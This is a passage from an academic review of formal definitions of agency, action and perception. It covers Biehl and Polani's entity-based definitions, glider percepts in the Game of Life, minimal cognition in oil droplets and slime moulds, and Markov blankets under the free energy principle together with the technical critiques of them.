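Biehl applies the definition to the patterns that complete local integration selects in the two small systems described earlier. In the system where neither bit ever changes, one such entity is the pattern in which the first bit is 0 throughout. The second bit could have had the same value while the first was 1 throughout. All four conditions hold, so the entity acts at each step by remaining 0. Biehl is not surprised that so weak a definition gives this result, since the bit determines its own future and is independent of everything else.

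The noisy system causes more trouble. Its two bits together usually keep their values but sometimes jump to another combination. Biehl compares two trajectories, one with a single jump and one with two. The entities selected in them have the same values at the first step, and so do their environments. At the second step, one entity occupies the first bit and the other the second. This is an extent action, but only noise can explain the difference, because the whole system was in the same state at the first step. Biehl also finds a more natural pair, in which the entities have different internal values at the first step and different extents at the second. The internal values seem to explain the different extents, but after the random case Biehl is no longer confident that they do.

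Biehl considers four diagnoses and finds a problem with each. One is that the definition of action may be too weak and should require the entity's present state to at least partly determine its next state. But if actions had to link each step to the next, it would be unclear why anyone should identify entities first. One could instead define actions and perceptions directly and let entities emerge from them, or do without entities altogether.

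This repair would also have limited effect. A natural way to make it in the perception-action loop is to require positive autonomy, which excludes the random bit in the table but keeps the constant bit. This requirement also makes having an action equivalent to having positive colonial individuality, even in systems with noise.

Another diagnosis is that the entity criterion admits patterns whose parts are not properly connected. Biehl would find this surprising, because the criterion requires some dependence between the parts however the pattern is divided.

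The result may also be correct but unintuitive. The criterion uses the probabilities of whole trajectories, so it could connect parts of an entity in ways that do not show up in a single step. But Biehl and Polani argued that if two entities in identical environments continue differently, the difference must come either from the entity or from chance. If this case is neither, their argument missed a possibility, and if it is chance, random events can be actions after all.

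Only goal-directedness might still exclude such cases. Biehl expects it to connect an entity's actions with its perceptions, so that the actions suit what the entity perceives. A random change would still count as an action, or a "proto-action", but an entity that made only random changes could not be an agent. The unchanging bit could not be one either, since nothing outside influences it and it perceives nothing.

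This would require a stricter notion of a goal than Biehl's working definition, which accepts any goal, so that even a bit that never changes always achieves the goal of staying the same. Randomness is also not always useless for achieving a goal, and Biehl and Polani mention random number generators as a possible counterexample. Both works leave the random-action problem to a definition of goal-directedness that neither provides.

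### Changing the terms of the interaction

Barandiaran and colleagues approach action from the other side, by asking what an agent does to its relation with the environment. The previous definition required only that the entity's own future could differ. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the agent to change some of the conditions Q under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write this mutual influence as two equations:

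dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Both equations treat the agent's state S and the environment's state E alike, so the asymmetry comes only from the agent's changes to Q.

The agent need not make such changes all the time, and it may be unable to change many of the conditions in Q. In the extreme case it may only be able to stop an interaction. Accidents can change the conditions too, but an agent does so systematically and repeatedly. What it achieves depends on the circumstances. The muscle movements that send a diver off a cliff would produce only a short hop on level ground.

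This account's weak point is its distinction between states and conditions. In the Game of Life, only cell values can change, and Conway's rule is fixed. Any condition p that an entity changes must therefore consist of cell values, and the rule produces that change like any other. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot be rewritten as ordinary variables in a way that restores the symmetry. That may hold for their continuous equations, but in a finite system whose complete state is known, someone still has to decide which variables are the conditions and which are the states they govern. One could choose as conditions the variables that change slowly and affect many others, but the equations do not require this choice.

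Interactional asymmetry handles the one-bit cases better. A constant or random bit that has no effect outside itself modulates nothing. But asymmetry still allows some arbitrary behaviour, such as Parkinson's tremors, so Barandiaran and colleagues, like Biehl, rely on goals to exclude movements that come from the agent but serve no purpose.

### Actions that exist for an observer

Action can instead be defined relative to an observer, without requiring events that no observer could predict. *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) does this for a passive observer who has a memory and receives a sequence of sensor values. An *apparent action* occurs when the same combination of sensor value and memory appears at two times but is followed by different sensor values. The observer then suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action is H(S′ | S, M),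 the uncertainty about the next sensor value S′ given the present sensor value S and memory M.

An observer watches a ball thrown into the air but sees only its height. The same height is followed by a higher one on the way up and a lower one on the way down. To an observer without memory, this difference is an apparent action. If the observer remembers the previous height, it knows which way the ball is moving, and the apparent action disappears.

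Biehl and Polani combine this with a measure of apparent goal-directedness, which is how much a standard compression program can shorten the record of observations. The record of a flying ball is highly compressible, but the ball shows no apparent actions to an observer with a memory. A particle jostled by the molecules around it shows apparent actions but hardly any pattern. A thief trying combinations on a safe shows both. Each attempt starts from the same position and continues differently, and the thief never repeats a combination.

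This approach compares different moments in one trajectory, whereas the 2017 definition compares different possible trajectories, so a bit that never changes shows no apparent action to any observer. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper's claim that its actions are apparent actions for every possible observer. A fair coin shows apparent actions, but its record cannot be compressed. An unfair coin passes both tests, although it is no more an agent than a fair one. If it lands heads 90% of the time, each toss has 0.47 bits of entropy, so there are apparent actions, and a good compression program could reduce a long record to about half its length.

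McGregor's *The Bayesian stance* (2017) also describes agency as something an observer attributes ("as-if" agency). According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), McGregor had earlier criticised the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues as hard to formalise, and proposed interpreting systems from outside without modelling how an act begins. The 2026 paper objects that predicting behaviour differs from finding the mechanism that causes it, and that whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the kind of agency the observer assumes.

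### A separate source of acts inside the system

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* therefore looks for a mechanism that starts an act from within. One can trace a movement back from the muscles to motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but there is no obvious place to stop. Describing the brain at a higher level does not solve this by itself. Let x be the detailed state of a brain, and let X = b(x) be a summary of it, such as a belief. Even if the rule for the next x mentions X, one can eliminate X by writing b(x) in its place. The paper concludes that such a summary has no causal power of its own.

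Its solution adds a second set of variables with its own rule. Suppose that x determines two functions, X¹ and X², as connection strengths determine what a neural network computes. A separate list of symbols, c, specifies an equation that the functions should satisfy, for instance that applying X¹ and then X² gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. The difference between the two sides is an error, and a feedback process adjusts x to reduce it. The list follows a rule P of its own:

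cₜ₊₁, wₜ₊₁ = P(cₜ, wₜ)

where w stands for further variables outside x. (The paper gives this rule its own time index.) An act begins when P changes the equation, because this creates a new error for the feedback process to remove. The paper identifies P with the "I" that initiates actions. It claims to meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, since c can change without any direct change in x and then influences x through the feedback.

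Within a wider system, however, c is just another set of variables. Combining both rules gives a single rule for x, c and everything else, which determines each act as completely as Conway's rule determines a glider. The paper accepts that its model breaks no physical laws, so it gives the agent no freedom from the dynamics. It offers a way to locate the start of an act, which works only if the causes stop at c. The paper also says that the "I" responds to past and present experience. If w carries that experience, the causes of an act extend back through w to the environment. If w does not, the acts begin inside the system but do not depend on anything that has happened to it.

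The extra structure does exclude the constant bit and the random bit, which have neither an equation to satisfy nor a feedback process. But this structure has to be found in the entity's mechanism, and the paper says that observable variables alone cannot describe how such a system behaves. The paper also has no clear method yet for intervening on the symbols in a real brain. The equation gives the feedback process a target, but the paper says it is not yet fully clear how a system would determine "meaningful" goals internally.

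## Deriving perceptions from the environment's effects on an entity

Biehl and Polani find an entity's actions by keeping the environment the same and asking how differently the entity could continue. They find its perceptions by keeping the entity's past the same and asking what difference the environment makes to its next step. This extends a standard method for the perception-action loop to patterns such as gliders.

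### Percepts in the perception-action loop

Let p(m′ | m, e) be the probability that the agent's next state is m′ when its present state is m and the environment's present state is e. Two environment states e₁ and e₂ are the same percept if

p(m′ | m, e₁) = p(m′ | m, e₂) for all m and m′

Grouping the environment states in this way gives the *sensor partition*. Each group is one possible value of the agent's sensor.

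Biehl illustrates this with an agent that has two possible states and an environment that has three. Given the agent's present state, the three environment states send the agent to the first of its two states with probabilities q, r and s. If all three probabilities are equal, there is only one group and the agent perceives nothing. If q and r are equal but s differs, there are two percepts, and the agent cannot tell the first two environment states apart. If all three differ, it can tell all three environment states apart. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 are enough for two percepts.

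The sensor partition loses nothing that affects the agent. Biehl and Polani state a theorem that inserting the sensor between environment and agent, and making the agent depend on the sensor's value alone, does not change the probability of any joint history. A coarser partition would not work because it would group together environments with different effects on the agent.

The definition requires comparing effects for every state the agent could be in. Suppose an agent consists of a shutter and a memory bit, and the bit copies the light outside when the shutter is open and keeps its value when the shutter is closed. Light and dark are then different percepts even while the shutter is closed, because they would have different effects if it were open. Biehl drops this requirement for entities and considers only an entity's actual past. An agent with a closed shutter then has a single percept,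 which is closer to how people normally talk about seeing.

What counts as a perception also depends on how far ahead the definition looks. If a signal needs two steps to reach the agent, it doesn't affect the agent's next state, but it does affect the next two states taken together. Biehl shows that looking further ahead can only split percepts into smaller groups. With a long enough time span, a signal would therefore count as perceived well before it arrived. Biehl's main definition looks one step ahead.

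### From a fixed agent to a pattern

An agent in the loop has a range of possible next states. A pattern's next configuration is already part of it, so Biehl and Polani again use other entities to supply the alternatives. For an entity x at time t, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect all the entities that are identical to x up to and including t and that still exist at t+1. This collection includes x itself.
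2. Collect the environments at t in which at least one of these entities can occur.
3. Sort the entities into *branches*, so that entities with the same configuration at t+1 belong to the same branch.
4. For each environment, calculate the probability of each branch.
5. Put two environments into the same class if they give every branch the same probability. These classes are the percepts of x at t.

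For the fourth step, let w(b, e) be the sum of the probabilities of all the entity futures in branch b, given the environment e and the shared past. The probability of the branch is its share of the total:

P(b | e) = w(b, e) / Σ_c w(c, e)

where c runs over all the branches. The division is necessary because the system may also develop in a way that leaves none of these entities in existence, and the probabilities would then add up to less than 1.

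In the second step, an environment qualifies only if it is compatible with some entity's entire future. Biehl defends this seemingly demanding requirement by arguing that in any other environment, no entity with this past would exist at the next step, so there would be no perceiver. In the perception-action loop, the agent always has some next state, so every environment that can occur together with the agent's past qualifies. The branch probabilities then reduce to p(m′ | m, e) for the agent's actual present state.

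Because of the division, the definition ignores any difference in the environment that affects only the entity's chance of surviving. Biehl and Polani do not discuss this consequence. Suppose that in clean water an entity moves left or right with probability 0.45 each and otherwise falls apart. In poisoned water, it moves left or right with probability 0.01 each. After the division, left and right each have probability 1/2 in both kinds of water, so clean and poisoned water are the same percept. Water that always kills the entity does not belong to any percept.

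### A worked example with two noisy bits

Biehl calculates percepts in the noisy two-bit system described earlier, where the pair of bits stays as it is with probability 0.97 and makes each possible jump with probability 0.01. Complete local integration selects these three patterns, among others, as entities. The columns are the three steps, and a dot marks a value that the pattern leaves open:

```
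              x          y          z
first bit     . 0 0      . 1 1      . 1 1
second bit    1 . 1      1 . 1      1 1 1
```

All three have the same past at the first step, when the second bit is 1. The environment at that step is the first bit, which may be 0 or 1.

Compare x with y when the environment is 0. The system then starts with the first bit at 0 and the second at 1, written (0,1). Two paths produce x:

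- (0,1) → (0,1) → (0,1), with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409
- (0,1) → (0,0) → (0,1), with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Together they have probability 0.9410. Two other paths produce y:

- (0,1) → (1,1) → (1,1), with probability 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097
- (0,1) → (1,0) → (1,1), with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

These add up to 0.0098. Dividing both sums by their total, 0.9508, gives 4705/4754 for x and 49/4754 for y, or about 99% and 1%. If the environment is 1, the two results swap. The entity x therefore has two percepts, one for each value of the environment.

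Now compare x with z instead. Unlike y, z fixes the second bit at the middle step, which excludes the path through (1,0). When the environment is 0, z has probability 0.0097 and the total is 0.9507. When the environment is 1, x has probability 0.0098 and z has 0.9409. The choice of comparison entity changes the results slightly:

| Comparison | Environment | Probability of x | Probability of the other entity |
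|---|---|---|---|
| x with y | 0 | 4705/4754 | 49/4754 |
| x with y | 1 | 49/4754 | 4705/4754 |
| x with z | 0 | 9410/9507 | 97/9507 |
| x with z | 1 | 98/9507 | 9409/9507 |

The procedure was supposed to use every entity with the same past, so that there would be no need to choose among them, but it cannot use both y and z. Since z is y with one more value fixed, y occurs whenever z does. The two differ at the middle step, so they cannot share a branch. They also cannot form separate branches, because branch probabilities add up correctly only if no two branches can occur together. When the environment is 1, the probabilities of x, y and z add up to 1.8917, but the probability that at least one of them occurs is 0.9508. Dividing each probability by 0.9508 would give shares that add up to almost 2 instead of 1.

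Biehl therefore has to choose a set of entities that exclude one another. Both choices in the table separate 0 from 1, so here they give the same percepts. Biehl attributes this to the small size of the example and expects different choices to give different percepts in general. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose one bit, *a*, is a fair coin toss and another, *b*, copies the environment. Three entities share a past, and at the next step the first has *a* at 0, the second has *a* at 1, and the third has both *a* and *b* at 1. If the first entity is compared with the second, each has a probability of 1/2 in every environment, so the first perceives nothing. If it is compared with the third instead, the first entity has a probability of 1 when the environment is 0 and 1/2 when the environment is 1, so it has two percepts.

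The calculation also shows that later steps can influence a one-step percept. When the environment is 0, the chance that the first bit will be 0 at the next step is 0.98, but the corresponding branch probability is 4705/4754 (about 0.99). These differ because a branch includes only futures that complete an entity, which here also depends on the last step. Biehl introduced branches to ignore differences that appear between entities only at later steps. They do this fully only if every possible future belongs to some entity, as in the perception-action loop.

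### Ruling out overlapping entities

The answer is unique again if two entities with the same past up to some time, but different futures, never occur in the same trajectory. This condition is called *non-interpenetration*. Under it, all the entities collected in the first step of the procedure exclude one another, so no choice among them is needed. The perception-action loop meets the condition because each trajectory contains exactly one history of the agent.

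Biehl also considers a stronger condition, under which entities that overlap in space and time never occur together. This seems reasonable for solid objects but is a problem for animals, since a cell and the animal it belongs to may both be entities. The weaker condition allows both, as long as they do not share a past and then diverge.

Complete local integration meets neither condition. Biehl suggests keeping fewer of its entities, for instance by dividing each trajectory into non-overlapping patterns in the way that gives the lowest integration value. The patterns chosen for any one trajectory would then not overlap, but a pattern chosen in one trajectory could still occur inside a larger pattern chosen in another, as y occurs inside z, so the formal condition could still fail. Preventing this would require counting a pattern as an entity only in the trajectories for which it was chosen,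 which would change the definition of an entity-set.

In the noise-free version of the system, neither bit influences the other, and Biehl finds no perception. If two entities have the same past and both exist at the next step, they are identical at that step, so there is only one branch and the environment makes no difference to it.

### What a glider can distinguish

Gliders are an example of such a classification for an entity that moves. Biehl and Polani describe their definition as formalizing Randall Beer's earlier work on the glider's *cognitive domain* and extending it to random systems. Maturana and Varela used this term for all the interactions an entity can have without losing its identity. For a glider, these interactions lead from one of its sixteen configurations to another.

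If the dead cells next to a glider's live cells count as part of the glider, it is surrounded by 24 further cells, which can take 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) combinations of values. More than 99% of these are destructive, meaning that the next arrangement of cells is no longer a glider. The rest fall into six classes according to how they change the glider's configuration, if changes that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as the same.

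Three cases show the range of effects. In each case the glider is the same, and "o" marks a live cell in its surroundings:

```
         no effect        destruction      reversal

now      . o . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
         . . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
         . . # . . .      . . # . . .      o . # . . o
         . . . # . .      . . . # . .      . . . # . .
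         . # # # . .      . # # # . o      . # # # . o
         . . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . o

next     . . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
         . . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
         . . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
         . # . # . .      . # . # # .      . . . # . .
         . . # # . .      . . # # # .      . . # # . .
         . . # . . .      . . # . . .      . . # . # .
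```

On the left, the extra cell dies and the glider continues as it would in an empty grid, so this environment and an empty one are the same percept. In the middle, a single live cell produces two more, and the result is not a glider. On the right, the four extra cells die but leave the glider turned 180 degrees, so it now heads up and to the left.

Beer first mapped the six classes by testing every combination of surrounding cells. Beer and colleagues also derive them from the glider's closed network of processes. They start with the sixteen sets of processes that their layout algorithm finds, one for each configuration, and colour the links between the sets, using the same colour for links that correspond under rotation or reflection. They then replace each set with the arrangement of live and dead cells that triggers its processes, and merge all links of the same colour between two configurations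 into a single arrow. In the resulting *interaction graph*, each arrow leads from one glider configuration to the next, and its colour shows which class of surroundings causes the change. This graph is identical to the one Beer obtained by testing.

This derivation supports the idea that an entity's organisation determines which differences it can register. The six classes follow from the ways one glider configuration can lead to another, and do not correspond to categories such as food or danger that an observer might bring to the grid. However, the network includes Conway's rule, so the classes come from both the entity and the dynamics.

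A glider does not perceive some of the cells that affect its survival. When it moves, its edge takes in cells whose values depend partly on cells one ring further out. Beer and colleagues say that the glider cannot sense this outer ring, although the ring helps determine where its viability region ends. Under Biehl and Polani's definition, the glider also does not perceive any cell that affects only whether it survives, for the same reason that the definition does not distinguish clean water from poisoned water.

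### Sensing and being pushed

Beer's classes and Biehl and Polani's percepts both rest on the assumption that an entity perceives the difference between two environments if it survives both and they affect it differently. Biehl and Polani define perception as all the effects the environment has on an entity, and do not distinguish between perception, experience and sensory input.

A bit that copies the environment at every step is a perfect perceiver by this standard, since it has a different percept for each environment. The environment also completely determines the bit's state, which is why the bit never acts under Biehl and Polani's definition of action. More generally, an agent in the perception-action loop perceives something in at least one of its possible states exactly when nC, the environmentally determined individuality of Krakauer and colleagues, is above zero. A positive nC therefore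 means both that the environment influences an entity and that the entity perceives it.

A further difficulty is that when an entity can move, part of its environment can become part of the entity, and the definition counts this as perception too. With the noisy bits, for example, x occupies only the second bit at the first step and only the first bit at the next. The first bit usually keeps its value between the two steps, so most of what x "perceives" is the value of a bit it is about to occupy, and hardly any of it is an influence on what x was before.

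There are good reasons to accept such a broad usage. It requires no list of sense organs, which a glider does not have, and no prior decision about what matters to the entity. It also covers any unfamiliar sense, because the classification includes anything that affects a surviving entity's next configuration. A narrower definition might exclude some forms of perception only because they differ from those of animals. The broad usage also takes account of the entity's own contribution, since an environment's effect depends on the entity's configuration.

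*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* argues for a narrower usage, although its topic is cognition in general. It defines cognition as a coupling of sensing and movement that serves the system's existential needs. A feather in the wind moves but does not behave, because it does nothing to stay in the air and being there does not help maintain it. Under the broad definition, the feather perceives every gust that changes its path.

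The paper's main example is a self-propelled oil droplet. A chemical reaction at the droplet's surface creates uneven surface tension, which makes the oil inside flow and drives the droplet forward. Such droplets follow gradients of acidity and can find the shortest way through a maze. The chemist Martin Hanczyc, who studies them, describes the surface as a sensor and the internal flow as a motor. Bacteria also follow chemical gradients, but by comparing present concentrations with earlier ones and switching between swimming and tumbling. This connects their movement to their metabolic needs. The paper argues that the droplet's movement does not serve its needs, because the droplet gets no energy from what attracts it.

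Bich and Moreno (2015), in *The role of regulation in the origin and synthetic modelling*, hold that a system with minimal cognition must be able to distinguish specific features of its interaction with the environment, and that this ability originates in basic mechanisms of biological regulation. In a passage quoted in *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?*, they say that external conditions directly control the direction in which a droplet moves, whereas a bacterium's movement comes from the same organisation that produces and maintains the bacterium.

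A slime mould can regulate its response to its own trail depending on its situation. It leaves slime behind as it moves and later avoids it, so it does not search the same ground twice. Oil droplets also avoid their own chemical trails. But when no unexplored ground remains, the slime mould stops avoiding its slime, whereas the droplets studied so far do not adjust in this way.

Flexibility alone does not separate sensing from being pushed, though. The agent with the shutter responds to light only some of the time, and it would do so even if a coin toss operated the shutter. A glider's response to its surroundings also varies, depending on its current shape. Powering its own movement is not enough to show that an entity senses, because the droplet does that too. The slime mould differs from these because its changes of response help to keep it going, so the narrower usage depends on the claim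 that the response serves a need.

That claim depends on what one takes the entity to be. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses the work of Matthew Egbert, who suggests looking at the reaction on the droplet's surface together with the flow and movement it causes. The reaction speeds up in more alkaline surroundings, and the flow carries the droplet towards them. If the entity is this self-sustaining process, its movement may well respond to its own needs. The paper's objection is that the movement is not regulated at the level of the whole system and benefits the droplet only by accident. But Egbert is treating the process, rather than the droplet, as the entity. The broad definition would assign percepts to both without settling which, if either, has needs.

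The two usages are compatible if the broad one sets an upper limit on what an entity can perceive. An entity cannot perceive the difference between two environments that affect it in exactly the same way, both immediately and later. If their effects differ, the entity may be sensing the difference or merely undergoing it. To distinguish these cases, the narrower usage needs a standard for what is good or bad for the entity. If that standard came from perception or action, it would be circular to combine this usage with Biehl's idea that goals fit an entity's actions to its perceptions.

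## Dividing an entity's boundary into sensory and active parts

A cell's membrane receives signals from outside and carries the cell's effects outward. Karl Friston's account of living things extends this picture to any system with a suitable statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, in which one part senses and the other acts. If the account is right, we can identify an entity's sensors and actuators by finding its boundary, without comparing the entity with others that could have been in its place.

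### Four kinds of state

Call the states inside an entity λ, the states outside it ψ, and the states in between b. The states in between are a *Markov blanket* if

p(ψ, λ | b) = p(ψ | b) × p(λ | b)

Someone who knows b then learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, or vice versa. The term comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that directly influence it), its children (the variables it directly influences) and its children's other parents. These other parents are included because, once we know an effect, learning about one of its causes can change how likely the others are. For example, if we know that a lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

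The formula does not specify the direction of influence, so it cannot distinguish sensing from acting. Suppose an external bit is a fair coin toss, a blanket bit copies it with a 10% chance of error, and an internal bit copies the blanket bit with the same chance of error. If the chain is reversed, so that the internal bit is the coin toss and the copying runs outward, every combination of the three values keeps the same probability and the middle bit is still a blanket. But the middle bit works like a sensor when the copying runs inward and like an actuator when it runs outward.

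Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, adds the directions. The blanket divides into sensory states s and active states a, and each kind of state may depend directly on only three of the four kinds:

| Kind of state | May depend directly on | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External (ψ) | external, sensory, active | the surroundings |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active | the surface of the membrane |
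| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal | protein filaments beneath the membrane |
| Internal (λ) | sensory, active, internal | the interior |

External states therefore reach the interior only through the blanket and never change active states directly. Internal states never change sensory states directly.

The table does not show which side is the entity. If we exchange "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active" throughout the first two columns, we get the same restrictions. The environment then counts as an entity too, and its sensors are the original entity's actuators. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to be the active source of the interaction, but these restrictions don't determine which side that is.

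### Boundaries that leak

A definition from AI alignment research uses the same directions but allows the boundary to be imperfect. It divides the world into an environment E, a passive boundary P, an active boundary A and an interior V, called the viscera. With a prime marking the next time step, two quantities measure the leaks:

- infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | P, A, E)

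Infiltration is the information the environment adds about the next state of the viscera and active boundary when we already know the present state of the viscera and both parts of the boundary. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outward. Both are zero if all influences follow Friston's table. Suppose the passive boundary and the environment are independent coin tosses, and the viscera copy the passive boundary 90% of the time and copy the environment directly the other 10%. Infiltration is then about 0.05 bits. If the viscera always copied the environment, it would be 1 bit.

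Infiltration resembles nC, the environmentally determined individuality of Krakauer and colleagues, but it excludes whatever enters through the passive boundary. It therefore separates influence that arrives through the sensors from influence that bypasses them. This only partly solves the problem of telling sensing from being pushed, because the passive boundary may include anything the environment changes directly, such as a dent in a stone.

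The definition also requires the viscera and boundary to follow a *decision rule*, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule has to keep predicting the entity over some period. A rule that soon destroyed the boundary would fail, because the environment would then affect the viscera directly, and the rule does not take the environment into account. The decisions need not be good, only predictable from the rule. Not every boundary crossing violates the rule. For example, when two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each may be following its own decision rule. The environment has a matching rule, so the two sides remain symmetric.

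### From a blanket to apparent inference

Friston makes a much stronger claim about the fourfold division. It concerns *ergodic* systems, in which the share of time spent in each state settles down to a fixed value over a long period. Let p* stand for these long-run probabilities. The argument has four steps:

1. Random disturbances constantly spread the system's states out. For p* to stay fixed, the flow (the average direction of change at each state) must counteract this spreading. It therefore climbs towards more probable states, while also circulating among equally probable ones. Friston compares this to walking up a winding mountain path.
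2. Internal and active states do not depend directly on external states. One can therefore average over the external states without changing the flow of the internal and active ones, which climbs p*(s, a, λ).
3. Treat each internal state as encoding a belief q(ψ | λ), which is a probability distribution over external states. The *free energy* is then

   F(s, a, λ) = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D[ q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ) ]

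The divergence D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities given the entity's states, and it is never negative. According to Friston's free energy lemma, internal and active states descend F. The second step already accounts for their flow without D, so D cannot contribute to it. Friston concludes that D is zero and the belief is correct.

The internal states then appear to infer what lies outside, and the active states appear to keep the entity in unsurprising states. Friston calls this behaviour almost inevitable in coupled systems with short-range forces, because distant parts cannot influence each other and whatever lies between them forms a blanket.

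The word "appear" limits the claim. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) points out that an observer can describe even a simple feedback system as performing inference, by ascribing to it a model that it does not itself implement. Even this modest reading requires the mathematics to be valid.

### When the influences do not produce a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in this literature, neither of which implies the other. The 2013 paper uses the restrictions on direct influence, and later papers use conditional independence in the long-run probabilities.

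A simple case shows why the restrictions are not enough. The sensory bit is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the internal and external bits both copy its previous value, which the table allows. The two copies always agree, but the present sensory bit gives no information about either of them, because both depend on an earlier toss that the boundary no longer records.

Biehl and colleagues give a continuous counterexample, with one variable of each kind:

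dψ/dt = −ψ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ds/dt = −⅔ψ − s − ⅔a + noise

da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔λ + noise

dλ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − λ + noise

These equations satisfy every restriction in the table, but the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given s and a. The paper also constructs a system in which inside and outside influence each other directly but are independent given s and a. A statistical blanket therefore does not show that a causal boundary exists.

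Conditional independence is also a severe requirement for anything with a memory, because the inside can never contain information about the outside that the boundary lacks at that moment. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut would violate this requirement when it looked away, since its boundary would no longer contain information about the nut's location.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how common blankets are in linear systems with random noise and weak interactions. If the interactions are weak enough to ignore their products, the restrictions on influence do produce a blanket. At the next level of accuracy, the remaining dependence between inside and outside is proportional to

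(s→ψ)(s→λ) + (a→ψ)(a→λ)

where each arrow stands for the strength of one influence. This is the same problem as in the coin example, where the sensory bit affects both sides. The sum vanishes if the two products happen to cancel, or if influence runs in a single circle from external to sensory to internal to active states and back. Stronger interactions generally destroy the blanket even in a circle.

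### What the inference argument does to the labels

The argument for inference also needs an assumption about the circulating part of the flow. If circulation links different kinds of state, the flow of one kind depends on more than how probability changes with states of that kind. A later version of the argument therefore assumes that there is no circulation between the inside, the outside and the blanket.

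Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption makes influence mutual in the systems they consider: if external states don't affect active states, active states can't affect external states either. Likewise, sensory states can't affect internal states, because internal states don't affect sensory ones. The four kinds of state then form a chain:

external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

The "sensors" have no direct influence on the inside, and the "actuators" have none on the outside. Biehl and colleagues call the two labels questionable in such a system. Aguilera and colleagues similarly find that the required interactions between different kinds of state must be symmetric. They regard this as highly unusual for living things, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings asymmetrically. This may be the most serious technical objection for an account of sensing and acting, because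 an assumption that supports the inference undermines the division meant to provide sensors and actuators.

The free energy lemma requires a belief that depends only on the internal state, but Biehl and colleagues found systems in which no such belief satisfies the lemma. In the chain of copied bits, when the copying runs inward and the blanket bit is 0, the correct probability of an external 1 is 10%, whatever the internal bit is. The internal bit cannot encode this because it sometimes copies the blanket bit wrongly. It can then be 1, which we might read as an 82% belief in an external 1, because 82% of internal 1s occur with an external 1.

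Even where the lemma holds, the belief may be wrong. The last step requires D to be zero, but the argument shows only that D does not change with the active and internal states. A constant D need not be zero, and Biehl and colleagues construct cases in which it is arbitrarily large. Later versions avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. In the chain of bits, that state always equals the blanket bit, so the belief is correct even when the actual internal bit is not. But the blanket alone then determines the belief, so it is unclear what the internal states contribute.

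Aguilera and colleagues also object to reading the flow as behaviour. The flow in the argument is an average over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, and this average need not resemble what happens on any of them. A pendulum, for example, passes its lowest point moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero although it is always moving fast. In the weakly interacting systems that meet the requirements, the average flow is zero to a first approximation while the most likely external state keeps changing. To that approximation, the average flow matches this change only if there is no noise and the entity observes its environment without affecting it, but an account of action can hardly be limited to that case.

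### Replies to the technical objections

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of the observations by Biehl and colleagues are correct but that none undermines the principle. They mainly discuss circulation between kinds of state and the difference between exact and approximate inference. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the argument can be repaired. They also exempt from their criticism models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, because those models don't try to derive the agent from a blanket.

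Sakthivadivel (*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, 2022) accepts that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct and that a formulation based on momentary states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a formulation based on whole paths would restore the free energy principle's explanatory power.

Using paths solves one of the problems. In the coin example, someone who knows the sensory bit's whole history can work out both copies, so neither copy adds anything about the other. More generally, if each variable's noise is independent and inside and outside start out independent given the blanket, the restrictions on influence guarantee that inside and outside are independent given the blanket's full history. The squirrel's memory is no longer a violation, because that history includes the squirrel seeing the nut. But this independence follows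 from the direct influences, so the sensory and active labels still come from the causal structure. The independence also doesn't show that the inside encodes correct beliefs.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) offers another reply by pointing to work on "soft blankets", which let some influence through. A blanket index measures the distance from a perfect blanket, which has an index of zero. As the number of dimensions grows, the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches 1. This answers the complaint that blankets are rare, but if almost any division of a large system has an approximate blanket, having one does little to distinguish an organism from an arbitrary region.

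### Choosing the inside first

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to the philosophical use of Markov blankets. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from *Friston blankets*. A Pearl blanket is a property of a model, and researchers use it to identify which variables a calculation can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world. The usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist. An argument for a real boundary needs further premises, and its conclusion then depends mostly on them.

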